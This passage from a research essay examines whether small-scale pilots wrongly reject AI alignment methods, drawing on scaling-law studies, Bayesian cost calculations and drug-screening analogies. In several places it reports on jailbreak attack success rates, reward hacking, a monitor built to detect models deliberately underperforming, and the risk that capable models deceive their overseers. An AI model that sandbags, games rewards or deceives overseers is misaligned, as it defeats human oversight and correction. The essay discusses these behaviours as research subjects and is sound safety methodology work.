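Comparisons across model families are no clearer. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that attacks succeeded 62% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 31% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models tended to do better overall, but with only seven models the correlation wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12).

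Size helped more consistently when Howe and colleagues trained models on examples of attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, though they used more computation. In the earlier report, training against random tokens also protected models from a different, stronger attack, but only in models above roughly 100 million parameters.

Larger models make better use of adversarial training, but the attacker still had the advantage at every size tested. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence might eventually need less computation than attack if the trend continues. Adversarial training is therefore hard to classify as a success or failure at scale.

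### Rewarding steps or answers

The reputation of process supervision has changed several times. The method gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision checks only the final answer. Process supervision appeals to alignment researchers because it rewards reasoning that people can follow and approve, and does less to encourage bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

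In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. A model trained to imitate human-written steps got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and one trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 23.5% wrong, so accuracy alone gave little reason to pay for step labels. Step feedback did improve the reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on final answers.

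A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for reward models trained on individual steps. They used GPT-4 models, harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels for steps. For each problem, a reward model picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. Choosing the most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time.

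Lightman and colleagues also ran the comparison on models pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation. To keep costs down, they used their large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers. Step feedback still did better at every quantity of data they tried. They concluded that the benefit doesn't depend on a large model, and that the amount of step feedback likely explained the difference from 2022. In their experiments, a small amount of step feedback worked about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback. The 2022 experiment used a large model but may have had too few labels. Lightman and colleagues described the advantage of step feedback as a negative alignment tax, or alignment bonus.

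In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed learned step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek argued that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking and has to be retrained, which takes more computation. DeepSeek instead based rewards on simple rules that checked answers and format. With these rewards, its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition. The report gives no scores for the step-reward experiments, so outsiders can't judge how badly they went.

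DeepSeek's decision is compatible with the 2023 result because the two groups used the reward model differently. Lightman and colleagues used it to choose among finished solutions, whereas DeepSeek wanted rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek agreed that step rewards were good for ranking solutions, but found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

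Rewards for final answers have since become the usual choice where a program can check them. They work less well for proofs, which often have no final number to check. In late 2025, DeepSeek trained a model to grade the reasoning in whole proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2. Credit for individual steps can also help a great deal when the steps are known in advance, as in Clay and colleagues' experiment with a competition problem. As of 2026, researchers have not solved how to score steps reliably when nobody has written them out beforehand. The changes in the method's results had more to do with labels, tasks and how researchers used the rewards than with model size.

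### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

These cases show that alignment methods don't always improve with scale. They can't show how often small experiments give results that are too pessimistic or too optimistic. People noticed preference learning and debate because early results were disappointing and later ones were better, so counting them as evidence for that pattern is circular. Many cases also don't fit in one category. Small experiments made adversarial training look weaker than it was at protecting against new attacks, but not at keeping up with attackers.

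Missing cases are a larger problem. When researchers wrongly drop a method and nobody tries it again, no one finds out that the pilot was wrong, so the number of known false negatives is too low. When someone retries a method and it fails again, the result is seldom published, which makes the known retries look more successful than they were. Wen and colleagues note that researchers usually publish only their final successes and leave out promising ideas that failed.

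Suppose 100 methods fail in pilots and researchers retry 12 of them on large models. Six work and six fail again. The researchers publish all six successes but only one of the failures. A reader would then find seven retried methods, six of which worked, and might conclude that 86% of methods that fail in pilots would work on large models. The true figure could be 50% if the researchers chose the 12 at random, or 10% if they were good at guessing which methods would work. The published evidence would be the same either way, but researchers would have missed 44 methods that would have worked in the first case and four in the second.

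The record of false positives is also incomplete. Methods that succeed in pilots are much more likely to get a large trial, so their failures have more chances to be discovered than the successes that dropped methods would have had at scale. This makes false positives look relatively more common. But companies have little reason to publish a large trial that found no benefit, which makes false positives look rarer. Wen and colleagues and DeepSeek reported such results, and there is no way to know how many others did not report theirs.

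Chance can make a method look better or worse in a larger experiment even when size has no effect. The best of many noisy pilots will usually do worse in a second trial, and the worst will usually do better, because luck affected their first scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result on each problem is biased upwards because it came from roughly 150 attempts.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a false trend in OpenAI's own data that came from how they selected test cases. They had measured how well a monitor could detect a model deliberately underperforming, using only cases in which a hint seemed to increase that behaviour. Late in training the hints had almost stopped working, and many of the remaining cases passed the filter by luck. The monitor appeared to be getting worse, but often there was no deliberate underperformance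 to detect. The researchers fixed this by selecting cases with 60% of the samples and measuring detection on the rest. After about step 600, too few cases qualified to report a result.

Automated research could fill some of the gaps, because software can record every failure. Chen and colleagues have records of 1,601 proposed methods, including the unsuccessful ones. But when they tested whether methods found on small models carry over to larger ones, they chose only from the leading methods. Such a test can find false positives but not false negatives, because it doesn't try the failed methods on a larger model.

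## Designing small tests that mislead less

Nobody knows how often failed pilots are false negatives, but researchers can avoid some of the mistakes that cause them. The best guidance comes from studies of how well small experiments with language models predict the results of large ones. Most of these studies concern pretraining or reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so applying them to alignment methods takes some guesswork.

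### Tuning small models properly

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data. Lourie and colleagues used a standard one:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

Here L is the error in predicting text, p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of data. The other symbols are constants estimated from results, and ε is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million.

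With 4 or 16 random hyperparameter settings at each model size, no scaling law appeared. With 64 settings, a scaling law was visible but could not be fitted precisely, and with 256 the fit was accurate. Most of the earlier researchers who concluded that models this small were too erratic to learn from had tried far fewer settings.

Small models need a wider search than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings are close to the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these settings, a researcher would need to try 37 on the smaller model and 10 on the larger.

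Poor tuning is a particular problem for new methods, because researchers can often copy good settings for an established method from earlier work but have to search for a new method's settings themselves. If they try only a few settings on a small model, a better new method could easily lose to an older one.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use identical settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with more of the duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, changed which version did better. They recommend judging each dataset at its own best settings. As a substitute that takes less compute, they trained small models at a very low learning rate, which ranked 23 datasets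 in nearly the same order as tuned 1-billion-parameter models did. They tested this shortcut only for choosing pretraining data.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on where to put a model's normalisation layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The original 2017 design put them after each main computation (post-norm), and a 2018 design moved them before it (pre-norm). A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most cases but post-norm for translation with plentiful data. Lourie and colleagues trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 to 512 settings at each size. They estimate that all of this took about as much computing as five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

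Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and pre-norm's advantage grew with size, which matches the field's current view. But the prediction for much larger models depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share the same ε. If they did, pre-norm would stay ahead, but if each had its own, post-norm would eventually win. Estimates of ε varied widely between samples of runs, even when the fitted curves agreed closely at the sizes tested. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn against choosing a method by extrapolating its curve far beyond the data.

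They also limit their advice to changes in the model itself. Error in predicting text is a good guide to ability only when the pretraining data stay the same. Alignment methods usually add new training data, so an alignment pilot needs a direct measure of behaviour.

### Methods that start slowly

A pilot can also be too short. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's success rate on mathematics problems rises during reinforcement learning. They fitted each method's results with an S-shaped curve:

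R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before training, C is the amount of compute used, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the method reaches half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 20% and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its starting point to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours, the first leads by 35% to 30%. They are tied at 5,000 hours, and by 16,000 the second leads by 54% to 48%.

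Khatri and colleagues saw early rankings reverse later in training. Raising the limit on the model's output from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens per problem slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Small batches of problems sometimes looked better early on, then fell behind larger ones. An implementation detail could also affect the performance ceiling. In one setup, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

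Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted results at 16,000 hours well, but the researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fits less stable. Many pilots would end before that point. Three repeats of the same training run gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between methods mean little. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that similar predictions in mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the compute, but predictions in coding and planning were less reliable. These curves describe longer training of one model, so they can't predict how a method would perform on a larger one.

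### Scores that hide progress

Pass-or-fail scoring can make steady improvement look like none. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, considered tasks in which every token of an answer must be right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, the chance that an answer of L tokens is fully correct is

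p^L

With five-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 60% raises the score only from 3% to 8%, a difference that could easily be luck on a test of 100 questions. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the score from 33% to 59%, so the same ten-point gain is much easier to see in a model that is already good.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the sudden jumps in ability reported on a large collection of tests involved two pass-or-fail measures. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size. Some small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic also did better than chance once the test had enough questions.

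The scoring method doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a threshold on two knowledge tests when it scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer. A continuous measure can also track the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that counting wrong tokens distinguishes poorly between easy and hard questions and is only loosely related to whether the whole answer is right.

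In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used Qwen2.5 models to compare SimPO, a preference-learning method, with imitation of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Like direct preference optimization, SimPO trains a model directly on preference comparisons, but it doesn't use the original model as a reference.

| Parameters | Before training | Imitation | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
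| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 85.8% |

Anyone who stopped testing at 3 billion parameters would have rejected SimPO, which did best at 7 billion. But the scoring required answers in a set format. Under more flexible scoring, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% instead of 10.7%. At 7 billion parameters, flexible scoring lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised imitation's by 3.9, which cut SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6. Format made little difference at 1.5 billion parameters, where SimPO was far behind, so it did catch up as the models grew. Li used the same learning rate for every method, so better tuning might have helped SimPO on the small models too.

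### Checking for the missing ability

A model that scores at chance on a task may be close to having the ability or far from it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning can distinguish these cases. They fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining, on a task the model could barely do. The more fine-tuning data they used, the earlier in pretraining the ability appeared.

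They described each model's score as flat until its text-prediction error fell below a threshold E, and rising after that. The threshold depended on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants estimated from results. By working back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they predicted when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

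On two of four tests, Snell and colleagues could predict the threshold using models trained with about a quarter of the computing needed to reach it, and on the other two, about half. If training data grow in proportion to model size, four times the computing trains a model only about twice as large, so the method can't predict very far ahead. They also caution that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. Even if a model has the ability an alignment method needs, the alignment method may still fail.

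### One size or several?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with scale on only 18 (39%).

The 39% describes one set of models' scores on tasks, not the benefit of any method, so it does not estimate how often pilots are right. Some trends also depended on the setup. Scores on a common-sense test changed direction in one study but improved smoothly in another that offered a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, a trend was hard to see among models of similar ability but clearer over a wider range. Testing a few widely spaced model sizes is therefore more useful than testing many that are close together.

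Testing one model size is sometimes a better use of compute than testing several. *DataDecide* (2025) ranked 25 pretraining datasets using models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters. The ranking correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairwise comparisons at 1 billion parameters, and none of eight methods that fitted trends across sizes did better with the same compute. This is good evidence for using one size to choose between datasets, but a test at one small size can't show whether a method needs an ability that small models lack.

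Repeating runs also helps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learning addition split into separate groups with good and bad results, even on a continuous measure, although only their random seeds differed. A single failed run may therefore just have had an unlucky seed. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models, found that rankings of small models were more likely to hold at larger scale on tests where differences between models were large compared with random variation. Averaging scores from several points in training also improved predictions about larger models.

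### A procedure for pilots

These findings suggest five steps, although none of the studies tested them together:

1. Before training anything, state the model size at which failure would count against the method, and why a model of that size should be able to use it.
2. Measure the ability that the method needs separately from the method's success.
3. Test at least three widely spaced sizes from one model family, with and without the method.
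4. Tune the method and its comparison equally thoroughly, try more settings on smaller models, and repeat the best runs with new random seeds.
5. Use a continuous measure alongside the pass-or-fail result that matters in practice, with enough test cases to detect a small benefit.

### Applying it to AI-written critiques

Suppose a team wants to know whether AI-written critiques help people find mistakes in summaries, and can test models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters. It decides in advance to count a failure as evidence against the method only if it happens with the 16-billion-parameter model and that model's critiques identify a planted flaw at least half the time. Labellers working alone found such flaws 27% of the time in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, so critiques that good should have plenty of room to help. The team needs the second condition because size alone is a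 poor guide to whether a method will work. Instruction tuning, for example, failed at 8 billion parameters in one model family and worked at 3 billion in another.

To measure how well models detect and explain flaws, the team prepares a fixed set of summaries and plants a flaw in half of them. Each model first classifies every summary as flawed or sound, then writes a critique, and experts check whether the critique names the planted flaw. The team scores the two tasks separately because a model can often detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. If the smallest model can't name the flaws, the team fine-tunes it on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 human-written critiques. Steady improvement would suggest that a somewhat larger model could learn the skill. Without any improvement, testing the smallest model's critiques on people would reveal little about the method.

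All three models critique the same summaries, because larger models' own summaries would be harder to critique. Some labellers in the pilot see no critique, some see one from each model, and some see one written by a person. If even the human-written critiques don't help, the problem may be the task, the instructions or the time limit, and a larger model may not fix it.

The human-written critiques also help to interpret a flat trend. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) used separate models to write an answer, criticise it and revise it. Enlarging the critic from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters made less difference than enlarging either of the other two models, but revision with even the smallest critic worked better than revision without a critique. Critiques can therefore be useful without becoming much more useful as the critic grows, perhaps because the larger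 critic's comments are hardly better or because the reader doesn't make full use of them.

To tune the models, the team might try 40 settings on the smallest, 20 on the middle one and 10 on the largest. If the computing needed per run grows in proportion to model size, this takes about as much computing as 18 runs of the largest model. Saunders and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, so their small models might have done better with a wider search. Paying people to judge every setting would be too expensive, so the team uses one fixed model to estimate the probability that each critique is helpful, and checks a sample of its scores against experts' judgments. Labellers who work without critiques need the same practice, pay and time as those who work with them.

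In the main test, labellers rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that a summary contains a serious flaw, then describe the flaw. The ratings can reveal small shifts in confidence that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Ratings of sound summaries show whether critiques also persuade people to reject them. Comparing a critique's wording with an expert's would be cheaper, but two critiques can share most of their words and still disagree about the flaw.

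The number of summaries matters as much as the choice of measure. Saunders and colleagues found an improvement from 27% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 110 flawed summaries in each group. If a small model's critiques raised the share only to 32%, the team would need about 1,300 in each group. A pilot with 110 per group would usually miss that smaller benefit, and the team might wrongly conclude that critiques start to work only in large models.

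The team then calculates the benefit of critiques at each size. Before looking at the 16-billion-parameter result, it writes down a prediction based on the two smaller models. If the largest model names most of the planted flaws and human-written critiques help, but the model's own critiques don't, the method has failed at the stated size. If the largest model can't name the flaws, the team should report that the experiment didn't test the method.

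## How much a failed small test should count against a method

After a pilot fails, a team can drop the method or pay for a larger test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the failure should change the estimated chance that the method works at scale. The inputs are that chance as estimated before the pilot, and the share of methods that pass such a pilot, both among those that work at scale and among those that don't. Nobody has measured these for alignment methods, so the values used below are illustrative.

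Suppose 20 of 100 methods would work at scale, and a small test wrongly passes 20% of the other 80. Then 64 of the bad methods fail. If the test passes 90% of the good methods, 2 of them also fail, so a method that fails has a 2 in 66 chance (about 3%) of being good. If the test passes only half of the good methods, 10 of them fail, and the chance is 10 in 74 (about 14%).

In general, if p is the prior chance that the method works, s is the share of good methods the pilot detects, and f is the share of bad methods it wrongly passes,

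P(works | failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

- s = 90%: 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.66 ≈ 3%
- s = 50%: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.74 ≈ 13.5%

The prior matters just as much. If the method had started with only a 5% chance of working, failing the weaker pilot would also leave it at about 3%.

If a pilot passes 20% of good methods and 20% of bad ones, a method that had a 20% chance of being good before the pilot has the same chance afterward, whether it passes or fails. A pilot may be like this when the model lacks a skill the method needs. Anyone who dismisses a failure because the model was too small should therefore have been ready to dismiss a success on that model too.

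### When a larger test pays

If a larger test always gives the right answer, it is worth running when

C < qV

where C is its cost, q is the chance that the method works given the failed pilot, and V is the value of finding a method that works. If V is $10 million, the larger test is worth up to about $300,000 after the stronger pilot and $1.35 million after the weaker one. A test that costs $800,000 would make sense only after the weaker pilot.

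Real tests sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose the larger test passes 80% of good methods and 5% of bad ones, and adopting a bad method costs $2 million. The most the team should pay for this test then falls to about $145,000 after the stronger pilot and $1 million after the weaker one.

A method that passed the weaker pilot has a 38% chance of working (10 in 26), so a team that can afford only one large test should usually spend it on a method that passed. The team should test a failed method first only if the test would cost much less or the method would be much more valuable if it worked.

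It can also be worth investigating the pilot before testing the method further. Suppose the larger, $800,000 test is perfectly accurate, and the team thinks its pilot is equally likely to detect 90% or 50% of good methods. If the method fails the pilot, it has an 8.6% chance of working, and running the larger test gains $57,000 on average. If the team could find out which kind of pilot it had, it would run the larger test only after a failure in the weaker kind. The average gain would then be $291,000, so finding out is worth up to $234,000. Checking whether the small model had the skill the method needs would often cost far less.

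Repeating the pilot may add little evidence, because both pilots can fail for the same reason. If a second weak pilot fails for reasons unrelated to the first failure, the chance that the method works drops from 13.5% to 8.9%, but if it fails because its model is also too small, the chance hardly changes.

### What drug researchers learned about screening

Drug companies test huge numbers of candidates cheaply and drop most of them. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory tools became vastly faster and cheaper.

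In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true usefulness in patients, both of which follow a bell curve. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with 0 is no better than chance. When good candidates were rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often increased the share of selected candidates that worked more than testing ten times as many candidates did.

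Scannell and Bosley also compared one good test with several weaker ones used in sequence. In the table, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. The last column can be calculated from the one before it.

| Tests in sequence | Correlation with usefulness | Candidates screened per good one found | Good candidates wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 29% |
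| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 86% |

An extra test can even make the selection worse if its results correlate strongly with an earlier test's but only weakly with patients' responses.

The follow-up paper, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example from the search for antibacterial drugs. Testing a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 was more productive than screening about ten million compounds against isolated molecular targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Scannell and colleagues also point out that rejected compounds never reach patients, so nobody can count the good ones among them. Similarly, nobody can count the alignment methods that were dropped but would have worked.

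The result applies less strongly to the example with 100 methods, because Scannell and Bosley studied cases in which at most a tenth of candidates are good. Under their assumptions, the two illustrative pilots would have correlations of about 0.86 and 0.46, a difference much larger than 0.1. Their account of the drug industry's decline is also a hypothesis. But the general lesson matters more as AI agents take over the search for methods, because ten times as many proposals would achieve little if tests on small models ranked them badly.

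### The case for testing on large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that many safety methods, including Constitutional AI and debate, "can only work on large models". A method that relies on a model to criticise an answer or follow an argument will fail when tested on a model that can't, however carefully researchers run the pilot. Anthropic adds that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, in which case researchers couldn't test remedies on weaker systems. It also wants to see how methods change as models grow. It concludes that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones of the day.

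The evidence supports a weaker claim. Constitutional AI made Zhang's 8-billion-parameter model safer but worse at conversation, and debate helped a tiny digit-recognising judge in 2018. Anthropic also didn't specify in its statement how large a model has to be. In September 2026 its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down to work on the alignment risks of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models a very rich source of insight. His comparison was about risks such as deception, not about whether Constitutional AI works, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement. But it shows how easily people can raise the required size after the fact.

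Anthropic admits its position involves a difficult trade-off. Safety research that depends on frontier models could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but researchers who stay far behind the frontier would make much slower progress on work Anthropic considers vital. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the same point about the company itself, writing that a leading company can do more to raise safety standards elsewhere, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

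Any such harm should be included in C. It is probably small if the team fine-tunes an existing model, but could be very large if the team has to build a more capable one. The need to test methods on large models is therefore a good argument for giving safety researchers access to them, but a weaker argument for building larger ones. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to find the second argument convincing.

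### The case for small experiments

Lourie and colleagues calculate that, when training data grow in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 with 134 million or 65,536 with 4 million. A team working with small models can use the extra runs to tune the method properly, which removes one common cause of false negatives.

Cheap experiments also let more people take part. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that governments should require large AI companies to release small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest private models and distilled from them (trained to imitate their outputs). Outside researchers could then check safety claims and study how the models work. An analog model would probably be a better stand-in for the large model than an unrelated model of the same size, but it might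 still lack a skill that the large model has.

The blog post *omniscaling to mnist* defends experiments on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues used for their first debates. There are far more plausible alignment methods than anyone can try, and small experiments speed up the search. The post concedes that MNIST alone isn't sufficient, but it recommends favouring methods that work at every scale. This rule would exclude any method that needs a capable model, such as AI-written critiques. That may be acceptable if plenty of other good methods remain, but it is a bad rule if only methods that need capable models can supervise capable models.

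Several small tests can sometimes reveal a benefit that a single one would miss. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a film recommender that did worse with information about genre when trained on a small part of the data, but significantly better when trained on all of it. One small test would have led the researchers to reject a useful feature. A single test on half the data wouldn't be safe either, because different kinds of information showed different patterns at small scales. The researchers suggest running several small tests and extrapolating the trend. They varied the amount of data, not the size of the model, so the method may not catch a benefit that depends on a skill small models lack.

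A very small budget also affects what a pilot should test. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) analyses small randomised trials used to decide which treatments to scale up. If the budget is tight and a trial must reach statistical significance, it is best to recruit everyone from one uniform group, because a varied sample leaves too little money for each group. By analogy, a team that can afford 200 human judgments might use them all on the one task where the method has the best chance of helping. A failure there would be more informative than a weak result averaged over ten tasks, although a success would give little evidence about the other nine.

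Small experiments may become more important as AI systems do more of the research. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* argues that the supply of human researchers is now the main limit on safety work. If AI systems do that work, compute may become the limit instead, and researchers may have to use models that are further below the frontier than the ones they use today. A misleading result from a small test would then do more harm, because more decisions would depend on such tests.

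### When success on a large model isn't enough

A method can also pass the larger test and fail later. People can currently check much of what models do, and methods such as RLHF depend on that. If a future system is better than its overseers at its task, they might approve bad work because it looks good. An AI judge already made this mistake with the small models that Zhou trained. Anthropic raised a version of this worry in a 2023 statement, warning that even if alignment turns out to be practically impossible, everything might look fine until very powerful systems exist.

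From this point of view, a test on today's large model is also a pilot. Suppose a large test passes 90% of the methods that will last, and the method with a 13.5% chance passes it. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the other methods, the chance rises to 74%. If it wrongly passes 30%, the chance rises only to 32%. The higher error rate may be more realistic when the test measures only how much people like the answers.

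Experiments can imitate the future problem of overseeing more capable models by making the overseer weaker than the model, as the debate studies did by hiding a text from the judge. This is a more relevant test than ordinary use, but it may still make a method look safer than it is if the model can't yet deceive its overseers on purpose. People who take this risk most seriously have less reason to reconsider methods that failed, since they worry mainly about methods that pass tests but aren't safe.

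### Asking for a reason first

People can excuse any failed small test by saying the method will work at scale, because a larger model is always possible. This excuse is circular if the failure is the only evidence that the small model was too weak. Scannell and Bosley make a similar complaint about the claim that drug research slowed down because the easy discoveries had already been made, which is circular if the slowdown is the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are hard. One response to the excuse is to demand a theoretical argument before paying for another test.

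Theory can also settle questions that experiments leave unresolved. According to Lourie and colleagues, the long dispute over normalisation layers ended only when a 2020 analysis showed that the pre-norm design gives a network better training signals at the start of training. Debate had a theoretical argument behind it from the beginning. After work with human debaters revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, theorists proposed a version of debate meant to avoid it.

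However, a theory that holds for ideal players can fail for real models. Debate's theory depends on the exchange between debaters, but in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Lourie and colleagues also recovered the answer about normalisation using only small experiments. Requiring a proof would probably have delayed RLHF, whose success owed a lot to better labelling. Asking for a measurable cause seems more reasonable.

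### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the disagreement is about how often pilots fail good methods and how much a larger test costs. The table shows when a perfectly accurate larger test is worth running after a failed pilot, assuming the same 20% prior and 20% rate of wrong passes.

| Cost of the larger test, as a share of the value of success | The test pays if the pilot detects fewer than |
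|---|---|
| 1% | 97% of good methods |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 15% | 44% |

A company that already has a large model may be near the top of the table, where almost any failed method deserves a second try, while a university that has to rent computing may be near the bottom. They could make opposite decisions even if they agreed on all the evidence. Researchers who think pilots are usually well tuned will also retest less than those who think most pilots use models that lack the necessary skills, and the published record isn't enough to show which group is right.

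They also disagree about what counts as working. A developer who wants a better chatbot next year can learn most of what matters from a large test today. Someone who wants to control systems more capable than people learns much less from a success on the same test, so V is harder to estimate and a bad method is more likely to pass.

### Making an appeal to scale testable

Bai and colleagues' warning about extrapolating from small models is a reason to consider retesting failed methods, but it doesn't identify which ones to retest. A defender of a failed method can make a specific case by naming the cause of the failure, predicting how results will change as that cause weakens, and stating in advance what result would end the effort. Similarly, Scannell and Bosley want authors in drug research to describe and justify each test's domain of validity, the range of conditions in which its results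 hold. Classical mechanics, for example, works for a jumping flea and the moons of Neptune but not for electrons.

A defender of prover-estimator debate, for example, might blame Guan and Hou's failed experiment on the models' inability to split a claim into relevant smaller ones. The defender could then predict that 8-billion-parameter models split claims well 20% of the time and 70-billion-parameter models 80% of the time, and that debate improves accuracy more as splitting improves. Researchers could test the prediction about splitting without any debate training. If larger models split claims no better, the proposed cause gives no reason to run the full experiment.

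If splitting does improve, the team trains the larger model, having agreed beforehand to stop if debate doesn't raise accuracy by five percentage points once the model splits at least 80% of claims well. Suppose the method had a 13.5% chance of working before this test, and the test passes 90% of good methods and 20% of bad ones. A failure would lower the chance to 1.9%. If success is worth $10 million, even a perfect third test would then be worth running only if it cost less than about $190,000. A defender who then blames something else, such as the estimator's poor probabilities, should first show that the problem exists and that a larger model or better training reduces it.
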